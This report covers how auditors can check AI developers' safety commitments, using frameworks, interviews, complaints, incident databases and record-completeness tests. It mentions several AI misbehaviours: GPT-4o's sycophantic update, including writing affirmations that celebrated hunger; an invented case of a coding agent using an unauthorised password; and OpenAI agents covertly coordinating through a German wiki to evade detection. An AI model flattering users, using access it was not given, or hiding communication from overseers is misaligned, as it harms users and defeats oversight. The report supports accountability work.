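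Sometimes the record is incomplete. The minutes might refer to a safeguards report that nobody can find, or the approval might name "Astra" without specifying a checkpoint. OpenAI might still have done everything right, but the auditor can't confirm it and should say so. If a manager then signs a statement that the missing report existed, the auditor has new evidence but still doesn't have the report.

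Sometimes an auditor has complete documents but still can't reach a finding because the rule is unclear. For example, it is unclear whether OpenAI's duty to halt began in August, when the company thought Astra might have reached the threshold, or only when it made a firm determination. If the duty begins only with a determination, the company can delay it by putting off the determination. Phrases such as "many hardened real-world critical systems" are also unclear, so two experts could read the same test results and disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold.

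### Can vague commitments be made testable?

If a commitment is vague enough that a wide range of conduct would satisfy it, a company can pass a review of it without doing much. Homewood and colleagues call this the measurability problem. They suggest that reviewers state when they can't determine whether a company has complied, and that companies require reviewers to list the commitments that need clearer definitions.

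The main proposed remedy is to replace optional clauses with if-then commitments. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, allowed that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. Nothing Anthropic did could have breached that clause. An if-then version might require that, if a model scores within five points of a threshold, two outside experts review the capability report and the company wait for their comments before launch. An auditor could check compliance using the model's score, the experts' names, and the dates of their comments and the launch.

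When a duty applies only if a model reaches a certain test score, the company usually still controls whether that condition is met. It could avoid the duty by running a weak test that keeps the score low, so the auditor has to check the evaluation as well as the paperwork. Homewood and colleagues also point out that some companies define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have deployed. To test such a rule, an auditor would need evidence about other companies.

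A company can also keep the framework's wording and translate it into controls that a reviewer marks yes or no. Homewood and colleagues list five controls for keeping a safety case accurate after deployment: two named monitors, an escalation protocol, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A reviewer can test a random selection of controls. But a company could pass all five while its safety case was wrong, because none of them directly measures accuracy.

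One proposal is to grade the maturity of a process on a five-level scale when the work is hard to reduce to yes or no. A company that has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities would be at level 1 if it did little or no forecasting, and at level 3, often the target, if it forecast consistently and used the results in management decisions. Grading gives more useful feedback than a pass or fail, but it takes more effort to set up and leaves more to the reviewer's judgment.

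### Have safety frameworks become easier to test?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) now makes it easier for auditors to test what the company publishes, but harder to test when it must stop. The first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This if-then commitment had a serious consequence, although an auditor would still have had to judge what "adequate" meant.

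The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its reason is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The recommendations call for a "strong argument" that a model is safe instead of fixed safety levels. Anthropic's roadmap goals are "not hard commitments", though it promises to grade its progress in public. Anthropic may be right about the risk of pausing alone, but its approach leaves an auditor with less to enforce. Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

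Some parts of Anthropic's policy are easier to test. An auditor can easily check whether Anthropic published a risk report on time and whether an outside party reviewed it. One of the policy's triggers for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' normal progress in one year. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold a year, and the doubled rate would be 81-fold a year. An auditor with Anthropic's figures could check that arithmetic, but the trigger also requires a plausible case that automation caused much of the speed-up, which is a matter of judgment.

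OpenAI's 2025 framework is more definite than its first, whose thresholds the company called speculative. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High and Critical as clear thresholds tied to specific operational commitments. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, counters that the High threshold for cybersecurity sounds vague and that it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice for the safeguards against misuse. Precise wording doesn't always help. One of the two tests for Critical self-improvement is that a generational improvement takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. An auditor could measure that, but only after the company had been past the threshold for months.

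Auditors also have to match each decision to the version of the policy in force that day, because developers revise their policies often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August while it was assessing Astra. Both companies keep separate documents for legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published one in May showing how its practices align with Californian and EU rules. If an auditor writes only "the company's safety framework", the phrase could refer to either document.

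OpenAI may yet adopt a rule that is much easier to test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An auditor could compare each document's date with the training records. However, OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, so the rule would also have to define how complete the documentation must be before training can continue.

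## What do interviews and observation add?

If the members of a release meeting had already agreed on the launch over lunch, the minutes won't show it. An auditor has to talk to people or watch them work to find out. Homewood and colleagues expect interviews and observation to reveal tacit knowledge, which staff have but never write down, and drift, in which daily practice gradually moves away from the procedure.

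What auditors can learn from an interview depends on whom they interview. Executives and board members can explain why they accepted a risk, which alternatives they rejected, and how much of a long safety report they read. Auditors can usefully ask each of them what result would have stopped the last launch. If three directors give three different answers, the release approval process probably doesn't constrain launches much, even if the minutes are orderly.

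The people who run a process know its exceptions, such as which step they skip when time is short or which alerts they have learned to ignore. A bad finding would also embarrass them, so the auditor should ask for a recent example and check it. Ordinary staff know whether anyone uses a procedure. If an engineer has never heard of the escalation channel, that is important evidence, but only about one team. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't shared with senior management.

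Auditors who work in a company's offices also have casual conversations with employees, who have not prepared their answers. These conversations are better as leads than as evidence, because there is no record of them and the employees may not have realised that their remarks could be used in the audit. The auditor can raise the subject again in a formal interview.

An auditor who sits in on meetings can see whether an objection changes anything. But those meetings may be more careful than usual, because employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, according to research that Homewood and colleagues cite as a benefit of reviews. It helps to attend many meetings and to compare their decisions with those of meetings the auditor did not attend.

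Working messages include emails, chat threads and tickets about anomalies and urgent requests. People wrote them before they knew how things would turn out, so they are good evidence of who knew what and when. Companies will probably resist sharing them more than they resist interviews. Homewood and colleagues rate the confidentiality of working messages as "high" and every kind of interview as "medium". An auditor can make the request easier to accept by limiting it to one incident and a range of dates.

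Inquiries to outside parties are rated "low", though managing them takes work from the company's teams. If a company reports that outside experts tested its model, the auditor can ask those experts how long they had, what they found and whether the company responded. The company may first have to release the experts from a confidentiality agreement.

### A walkthrough from first alert to closure

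In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one piece of work from start to finish and notes each step and who was responsible for it. Financial auditors do this with the same documents and software that the staff use.

In an invented example, a monitor raises an alert at 02:10 because a coding agent inside the company used a password that nobody gave it. The auditor picks this case from the raw alert log, because a list of closed incidents would omit any that staff never opened. The auditor then gets the version of the procedure that applied that night and asks each person who handled the incident to show what they did on their own screen.

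| Written procedure | What the file contains | What the auditor learns from the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| The on-call engineer reviews the alert within 30 minutes | A ticket opened at 02:31 | The same alert had appeared four times that week, and colleagues had dismissed it |
| The engineer pauses the agent | A note that the agent is paused | The engineer had no permission to pause it and waited until 05:40 for a colleague who did |
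| The safety lead rates the severity within four hours | A rating of "low" at 06:00 | The lead chose the rating before finding out what the password opened |
| The head of security reviews any incident rated above "low" | Nothing, as the rating was "low" | The head of security first hears of the incident from the auditor |
| The agent's team fixes the cause within ten days | A ticket closed on day nine | When an engineer repeats the agent's action in a test environment, the password still works |

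A reviewer with only the file would have found every step complete and every deadline met.

The auditor should also ask each person whether that night was typical and what happens when the next person in the chain is on holiday. Some departures from a procedure, such as phoning a colleague instead of waiting for a form, improve safety, and the auditor should report these as a reason to change the procedure.

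A walkthrough can show the auditor which problems to count, though a single one can't show how often they occur. For example, if one engineer can't pause the agent, the auditor can check the permissions of everyone on the on-call list to find out how many others can't.

The same method works for a release decision. With the dated reports and approvals in hand, the auditor can ask the person who compiled the capabilities report to show which results they left out, and ask the executive who approved the release to show which files they opened first.

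### Why do staff hold back?

Homewood and colleagues give several reasons employees might withhold or alter what they tell a reviewer. Some fear retaliation from managers or peers, and some doubt that speaking up will change anything. Employees may want to protect their high pay, and a team may have an open or unspoken agreement to keep quiet. One study the paper cites found that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a model launch or a rise in the company's market value could be such a reward. Employees may also worry that answering an outsider's questions would breach their confidentiality agreements.

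These findings make self-censorship plausible at AI developers, but they don't measure how common it is. Even moderate self-censorship would make interviews that reveal no problems weak evidence that none exist. In a hypothetical department of 40 people, five know about a breach of the safety framework. The auditor interviews a random sample of the department, and each interviewee who knows about the breach mentions it with the probability shown.

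| People interviewed | Chance that each person who knows would speak | Chance that the auditor hears of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 33% |
| 20 | 30% | 56% |
| 10 | 60% | 57% |
| 40 | 30% | 83% |

With ten interviews and a 30% chance of candour, the auditor would hear nothing about a real breach two times out of three. Doubling candour helps about as much as doubling the number of interviews. The table also assumes that the five people decide independently whether to speak. If they have agreed that either all of them will speak or none will, interviewing all 40 people gives the auditor only a 30% chance of hearing about the breach.

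### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. The Journal's sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

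OpenAI has said little about why it fired the three researchers. It first said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but Forlini reports that it gave no specific reasons and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October it added that its investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns and said it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

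The researchers had published their own account the day before, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each also posted on social media. They describe three different situations:

- **Korbak** says that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning possible to monitor. The letter states that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
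- **Wang** says that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given that access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes.

All three deny leaking information to the press about OpenAI's Astra model. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

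The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but an auditor with access could check some of the main disagreements. OpenAI says the three researchers violated "clear policies" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak and colleagues reply that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. Dated copies of those policies and Korbak's messages to METR would probably resolve much of his case, and METR should have its own copies of the messages. Wang's account depends partly on whether the IT department has a record of her request.

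The firings could make staff less candid whichever account is correct. An OpenAI engineer deciding how frankly to answer an auditor knows that the company dismissed METR's main technical contact but doesn't know which act led to the dismissal, so the safest response is to say less. If the dismissals had nothing to do with METR, a more specific explanation from OpenAI would reassure its staff, although privacy or legal advice may prevent it from giving one.

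It is unclear how large this effect has been. Korbak et al., who have a stake in the dispute, write that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened, since METR has agreed to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But a contract that gives reviewers access doesn't by itself make clear what employees may tell them. Korbak et al. ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

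That request would be a sensible condition for any audit. Homewood and colleagues recommend appointing a liaison to coordinate a review. Because the liaison will often handle the most sensitive exchanges, the company should put in writing before the audit starts what the liaison may share, with whom, and who can approve exceptions. The contract with the auditor could also forbid the company from punishing staff for honest answers within the audit's scope.

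### Which protections work?

The simplest protection is for the auditor to choose the interviewees at random. If the company picks the ten people to be interviewed, it can leave out all five who know about a breach, and the auditor then has no chance of hearing about it in the interviews. Random selection also protects those who speak, because nobody had to volunteer. The case for it is statistical and doesn't depend on how honest people are.

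Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews that are "credibly anonymous", but cite no research on how well they work. Privacy makes sense because few people will criticise a manager who is in the room. But removing the name from a quotation may not protect the source if only two people could have known the fact it contains. The auditor can interview more people than necessary and look for a document that supports the same point, so that the report doesn't have to rely on the interview.

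Anonymous surveys have a similar problem in small teams. Survey researchers sometimes use randomised response to give people deniability. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. No single "yes" shows whether that person's true answer is "yes", but the auditor can still estimate the overall figure. If 60% of 200 employees answer "yes", about 50 of those percentage points come from people who flipped heads. The other 10 come from the half of the staff who answered truthfully, so the estimated true figure is 20%. The 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. With 20 employees it would be about 43 points, which makes the method useless for a small safety team.

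Aviation provides better evidence that people will report problems if they have protection. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from US pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removed their names. The aviation regulator is generally barred from using a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it involves an accident or a crime. The system has received well over a million reports, so many people evidently trust it. However, that total doesn't show how many problems went unreported. Pilots are also often reporting their own honest mistakes, while an AI researcher might have to report a decision by the executive who sets their pay.

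Homewood and colleagues also recommend whistleblower protection, though they cite a paper on AI regulation rather than a test of such protections. How much this helps an auditor depends on whom the law protects staff for telling. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the problem, but it does not list private auditors. Employees who speak to an auditor therefore depend mostly on the audit contract and the company's own policy for protection.

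Another suggestion, for which Homewood and colleagues cite one study, is to pay bonuses for compliance and penalize breaches. This could backfire in an audit, because a team that would lose a bonus over a breach has a reason to hide it. Rewarding staff for reporting breaches would avoid this problem. A company can also counter the belief that speaking up is pointless by showing employees what changed after the last audit. Homewood and colleagues propose giving employees a lightly redacted copy of the report, which would help.

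### When an interview contradicts a record

AS 2201, the US standard on auditing financial controls, roughly ranks the ways to test whether a control works, from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents and carrying out the control again. Asking alone is never enough. This ranking suits questions such as whether a filter was active, but an interview may be the best evidence for others, such as why a committee ignored a warning.

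If an approval form is dated 18 August but an engineer says that a manager filled it in on the 25th, after the launch, the auditor should first check whether the two accounts really conflict. The manager may have approved the release by email on the 18th and completed the form a week later, in which case the date is misleading but the approval came in time.

If they do conflict, the auditor has to consider how often each kind of statement would occur if it were false. If an auditor puts the chance of backdating at 5%, an engineer who knew of backdating would mention it 60% of the time, and an engineer would allege it wrongly, through a mistake or a grudge, 3% of the time, then an allegation is 20 times as likely if the form is backdated. It raises the probability to about 51%, whereas silence would lower it only to about 2%. These inputs are guesses, but an allegation would outweigh silence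 under any similar assumptions, because many people who know about a problem keep quiet and few invent one.

A probability of 51% justifies more work but falls well short of a finding. The auditor's next step is to look for a source that neither person controls, such as the document system's record of when the form was created. A second interview helps only if the witness saw the event, since two people who heard the same rumour amount to one source. A statement that harms the speaker's interests deserves extra weight, so a manager who admits to backdating the form is more convincing than one who denies it.

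If no further evidence turns up, the auditor should report both the form and the allegation and conclude that the approval date is unconfirmed. To protect the engineer, the auditor can attribute the doubt to "evidence obtained during the audit" and leave out the team and the interview date.

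## What can users, outside researchers and public documents tell an auditor?

Customers, security researchers and journalists don't usually depend on an AI company for their pay, so they have less reason than its staff to hold back. They also tend to keep their own copies of what they wrote. Some of their evidence is public, but the rest goes to the company as bug reports, complaints and letters, which an auditor has to ask for.

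The reports people send to a company vary widely in quality. A user may complain only that the chatbot "got weird", while a security researcher who reports a vulnerability normally lists the steps that trigger it, so an auditor can repeat them. But researchers who want a bounty look where the company pays one, so a lack of reports about other parts of the system may only mean that nobody looked there. Letters from academics, campaign groups and regulators are often most useful for showing that the company had heard of a problem by a certain date. The auditor can also ask the senders for copies, to help check whether the company handed over its whole file.

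### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

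The evidence before launch was mixed. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, which it later called "the wrong call".

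The update reached users on 24 and 25 April, and complaints followed. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days, then changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

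Users had therefore supplied evidence both for and against the update. A rating mostly reflects whether one answer pleased the person who got it, so flattering answers do well. People complained when they looked at the answers more critically or tried prompts designed to show how far the flattery would go. An auditor who sees "positive user feedback" in a launch file should ask what the company asked its users.

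OpenAI's first explanation said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin". The longer account, on 2 May, is unusually candid, but it gives no figures for complaints, testers or participants in the A/B test. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI reacted to thousands of reports or to a few prominent posts. An auditor could have found out from these records:

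| Question | Records to request |
|---|---|
| What worried the testers, and who knew? | Their notes from before the launch, and the papers that the decision-makers received |
| How much did users like the update? | The design of the A/B test, the number of participants and the individual ratings |
| Did the new reward cause the problem? | The weight of each reward signal, and checkpoints trained with and without the new one |
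| When did users start to object? | Complaints with their times of arrival, from several weeks before the launch onwards |
| Why did OpenAI act on Sunday? | Staff messages from that weekend, and the change history of the system prompt |
| Has OpenAI kept its promises since? | Sycophancy results for each later launch, and a list of launches that such results delayed |

The last row matters most today. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. If no such problem has delayed a launch since May 2025, the auditor should look for cases where testers objected and the company launched anyway.

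### Who complains, and about what?

Users complain only if they notice a problem, blame the model for it, know where to report it and think reporting is worth the effort. A user whose bad plan the model has praised may be pleased with the answer and not notice the sycophancy.

People who never used the product are even less likely to reach its developer. In one recent entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms, an AI tool that transcribed an Australian patient's appointment wrongly added to her medical record that she took psychedelic mushrooms. She found the error, but a patient would naturally complain to the clinic, and the company behind the model might never hear of it.

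Companies can find some failures that users don't report by reading their conversations. Sheahan describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to infer from users' responses that a model has done something wrong, and an auditor could ask for the findings. The method should work well when users push back or repeat a request, but it seems less promising when a bad response pleases or fools them.

The number of complaints also depends on publicity. Suppose a fault affects 10,000 users in a week and one in 500 reports it, so the company gets 20 complaints. A newspaper then covers the story. By the next week the company has reduced the number of affected users to 5,000, but one in 50 now reports the fault, so the company gets 100 complaints. Complaints have risen fivefold even though half as many users were affected. To see the real trend, the auditor needs a measure that doesn't depend on whether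 users report the fault, such as a random sample of conversations from each week.

Something similar happened in September 2026, after a group of researchers told Reuters that AI agents from OpenAI had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German programming wiki. The agents had used it as a message board. Volunteers then looked for more cases and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The rise in reports is weak evidence that agents had become more active, because many more people were searching.

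Complaints can show that a fault exists, but they are much less useful for showing how common it is. An auditor can confirm a fault by reproducing it from a single complaint, but a lack of complaints is almost no evidence that the system is free of faults.

### How can an auditor follow complaints to their resolution?

If a company received 50,000 complaints last year and filed 2,000 under "safety", the auditor should first check that the total covers every channel, including the button in the app, the support and security inboxes, the legal department, the team that reads social media, and letters to executives, which are easy to forget.

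The auditor samples the 2,000 complaints that staff labelled as safety complaints, and also reads a random 300 of the other 48,000 to find any that staff misfiled. Say three of the 300 describe a safety problem, such as a chatbot that encouraged someone to stop taking their medication. That is 1%, which suggests about 480 misfiled safety complaints in all, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 100 to 1,400. At the top of that range, the company's count would leave out about two in five safety complaints. The auditor should read every complaint that mentions a death or serious injury, because these are too important to sample.

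For each sampled case, the auditor starts with the user's original message, because a support agent's summary may omit the alarming part. The file should then show who assessed the complaint, how long that took, what they found and what the company changed. "Closed" can mean that an engineer fixed the fault, that the case duplicated another one, or that the user stopped replying. If the case was closed as a duplicate, the auditor has to check the original case too, since many complaints may be closed as duplicates of a single ticket that nobody has worked on.

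The auditor can test a claimed fix by sending the user's prompt to the current system. One good answer is weak evidence of a fix, because a model's answers vary. If the fault still appears in 10% of answers, a single attempt has a 90% chance of missing it, and the auditor needs 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. The auditor should also try rewording the prompt, in case the company blocked only the exact wording in the complaint.

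When a researcher writes publicly about a flaw they reported, the auditor can also look for that report in the company's queue and check whether the dates agree.

### Three uses for a public document

Public material includes system cards, press releases, regulatory filings, papers by the company's staff, outside analyses, news coverage and users' reviews. An auditor can verify the claims in this material, compare private records against it, and use it to find leads.

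Many claims in public documents are specific enough to check. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that its risk assessments draw on monitoring after release and, where applicable, on investigations of serious incidents. An auditor could see whether the first risk assessment OpenAI completed after learning of the DseWiki episode mentions that episode. If it doesn't, the auditor can ask who decided the episode wasn't relevant.

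An auditor can compare a system card with the internal report behind it to check whether the scores, checkpoints and caveats match. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. An auditor who has both documents can tell, and can also judge whether each omission protects sensitive information or only spares the company embarrassment.

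Auditors can also compare what companies tell different audiences. US companies that register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their material risks to investors in public filings. They face liability for misstatements, so they have good reason to word these filings carefully, but the filings leave a lot out. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings that the companies involved had made before and after each one. In half of the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk in neither filing.

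The gaps depend on the type of harm. When a system failed, made errors or came under attack, the company's filings mentioned that type of risk in 67% of cases. For "social system harms", such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes, the figure was 2%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. But it did not warn them, before or afterwards, about the type of risk involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish media outlets by 60–80%.

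The figure of one half depends on how narrow the risk categories are. With seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones, the share of missed incidents falls to 42%, and it is still 26% if a mention of any AI harm counts. The omissions may also be lawful, since companies have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. An auditor can rely on a filing as a record of what the company told investors, but not as a checklist of what could go wrong.

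Outside analyses are often most useful as leads. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group says that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and has not done so. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept the assessments private or never wrote them, but an auditor could find out with one request.

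Leads can also help an auditor search private records. Most of the volunteers' finds were small, and nobody had traced most of the newly discovered sites to any company, as Axios reported. The volunteers could read the agents' posts but couldn't see who ran the agents. OpenAI's auditor would have millions of log entries but wouldn't know which websites to search for. A list of 14 addresses would make that search quick. Papers by a company's own staff can also give an auditor something to search for, such as an internal model or a monitoring method that appears in no system card.

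### How much do developers publish?

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), run by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) with other researchers, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models and practices. The latest edition, from December 2025, rates 13 companies on 100 indicators. The researchers asked each company to report on itself, and seven did. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers compiled reports from what they could find and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

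The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall is probably because the researchers made several of the index's indicators stricter and added new ones. Companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

IBM scored 95, and without it the average would be four or five points lower. Alibaba scored 26, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) says these last two disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Among the six companies in all three editions of the index, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to last in 2025, while Anthropic rose from fifth to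 second.

A high score means that a company has published a lot, not that what it published is true or that its model is safe. IBM's score of 95 mainly means that IBM is easier to check. Low scores are more useful to an auditor, because each missing indicator is something to request privately. The 2025 edition covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so an auditor of a newer model should go through the indicators again.

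### What do incident databases contain?

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI, and their totals differ enormously.

| Source | Size | How entries get in |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Numbers up to 1,697 in September 2026 | Editors add incidents, mostly from press reports |
| OECD monitor | About 17,991 incidents and hazards in late September 2026 | Software finds them in news articles |
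| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 | Researchers merged three databases and screened the OECD's entries for actual harm |

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has the highest count partly because it includes hazards, events that could have caused harm but didn't. After screening and merging, Allmendinger and colleagues counted only 6,129 incidents from its monitor. They took the remaining 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and a third collection, AIAAIC.

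The machine-written entries also contain errors. The OECD has at least three entries for the DseWiki episode, which took place in 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates it to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates it to spring 2024. The third combines it with the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who counted entries would record this one episode as several incidents in three different years.

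Trends are just as hard to read, because editors of the AI Incident Database often add old cases. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives a record 362 reported incidents for 2025. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the database added 148 from May to July 2026, a rate of almost 600 a year. In September 2026, editors added the case of a police lieutenant in Kansas who had used licence-plate readers to track his estranged wife, based on a news report from 2022. That case also has nothing to do with frontier AI, and an auditor who wants a frontier developer's record will have to filter out many others like it.

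The largest gap in the databases is probably incidents that never reach the press. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied. An auditor can use the databases to find cases to ask about and to check whether the company's internal incident list includes the public ones, but not to show that the list is complete.

### What do mandatory reports add?

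Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. A report under California's SB 53 must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. Members of the public can file reports too. An auditor will usually have to get copies from the company, because California exempts the reports from public-records requests and can't release aggregated data until 2027, according to AI CERTs, a training company. EU authorities also receive reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and the public doesn't see those reports either.

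The definitions leave out a lot. Most of California's definition of a "critical safety incident" requires a death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so the law didn't cover the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) also concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

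Voluntary disclosure fills part of this gap. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not publicly disclosed the DseWiki episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 16 September it published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models and a framework for tracking and disclosing such cases, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Outsiders can read the six reports but don't know how many other cases OpenAI considered. An auditor should ask for the full list of cases considered, and for OpenAI's reason for leaving out each one it neither published nor reported to a regulator.

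## How can an auditor tell that evidence is missing or altered?

If a safety incident is missing from a company's records, an engineer may have forgotten to file it, which is an error. A manager may have given the auditor only the records of incidents that ended well, which is selective disclosure. Or someone may have deleted or rewritten the record to hide a breach, which is deception.

Ordinary audit methods are good at finding errors because a mistake in one record often conflicts with another, and nobody has arranged the evidence to hide it. They can also expose selective disclosure if the auditor chooses what to examine. They are much weaker against deception because someone who knows which records the auditor will compare can alter all of them. Brundage and colleagues expect only AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits to address deliberate deception.

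An auditor who finds a problem should try to find out which of the three it was. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, notes that fraud ordinarily has wider implications than error. The company can correct a mistaken date, but if someone forged the date, the auditor has reason to doubt everything else that person supplied.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Suppose a company has 1,000 escalation records and 20 of them show a breach of its safety framework. An auditor who reads 150 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the company removes those 20 first, the auditor will find no breach even by reading all 980 that remain, which is the same result an honest company with no breaches would produce. Removing only 15 of the 20 still cuts the auditor's chance of finding a breach to 56%.

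Under AS 2315, an auditor looking for missing records samples from a source that still includes the omitted items. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, an accountant starts with shipping documents and checks that each shipment appears in the accounts. An AI auditor can start with the monitoring system's raw alerts and check that each has the escalation record it should have produced. If 1,000 alerts should each have a record but 20 records are missing, a random sample of 150 alerts has a 96% chance of including at least one alert without a record. To avoid detection, the company would have to remove the alerts as well.

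Sometimes the company can't find a record that the auditor selected. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether their conclusion would change if the missing items were wrong. If three of the 150 files are missing and the other 147 show no breach, the breach rate in the sample could be as high as 2%. If that rate would change the conclusion, the auditor needs other evidence about those three cases. The auditor also has to ask why the files are missing, since the reason may affect the assessment of fraud risk and management's integrity.

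### Which sources are independent?

Many company records leave traces elsewhere, and the auditor can use these to check whether a list is complete.

| List from the company | Source to compare | What a mismatch could mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation records | Ticket numbers that software assigns in order | Someone deleted a record | Abandoned drafts used up numbers |
| Papers for a release decision | Access logs of the document system | Members read a report that is not in the file | Someone renamed the report |
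| Safety staff available for interview | Payroll | The company left someone out | The person changed teams |
| Data centres | Electricity bills | The company runs a site it didn't list | The site houses no AI chips |

A mismatch between two sources is a reason to ask questions, though many mismatches will turn out to be harmless. Agreement between them is weak evidence if the same administrator can edit both, so copies held outside the company are more useful. For example, suppose a company says it received 300 reports in a year and numbered them from 1. If a security researcher has an email from that year acknowledging report number 640, the auditor has reason to ask why the numbers differ. Power use and records of computing work can also point to hidden training runs, although compute accounting has wide margins of error.

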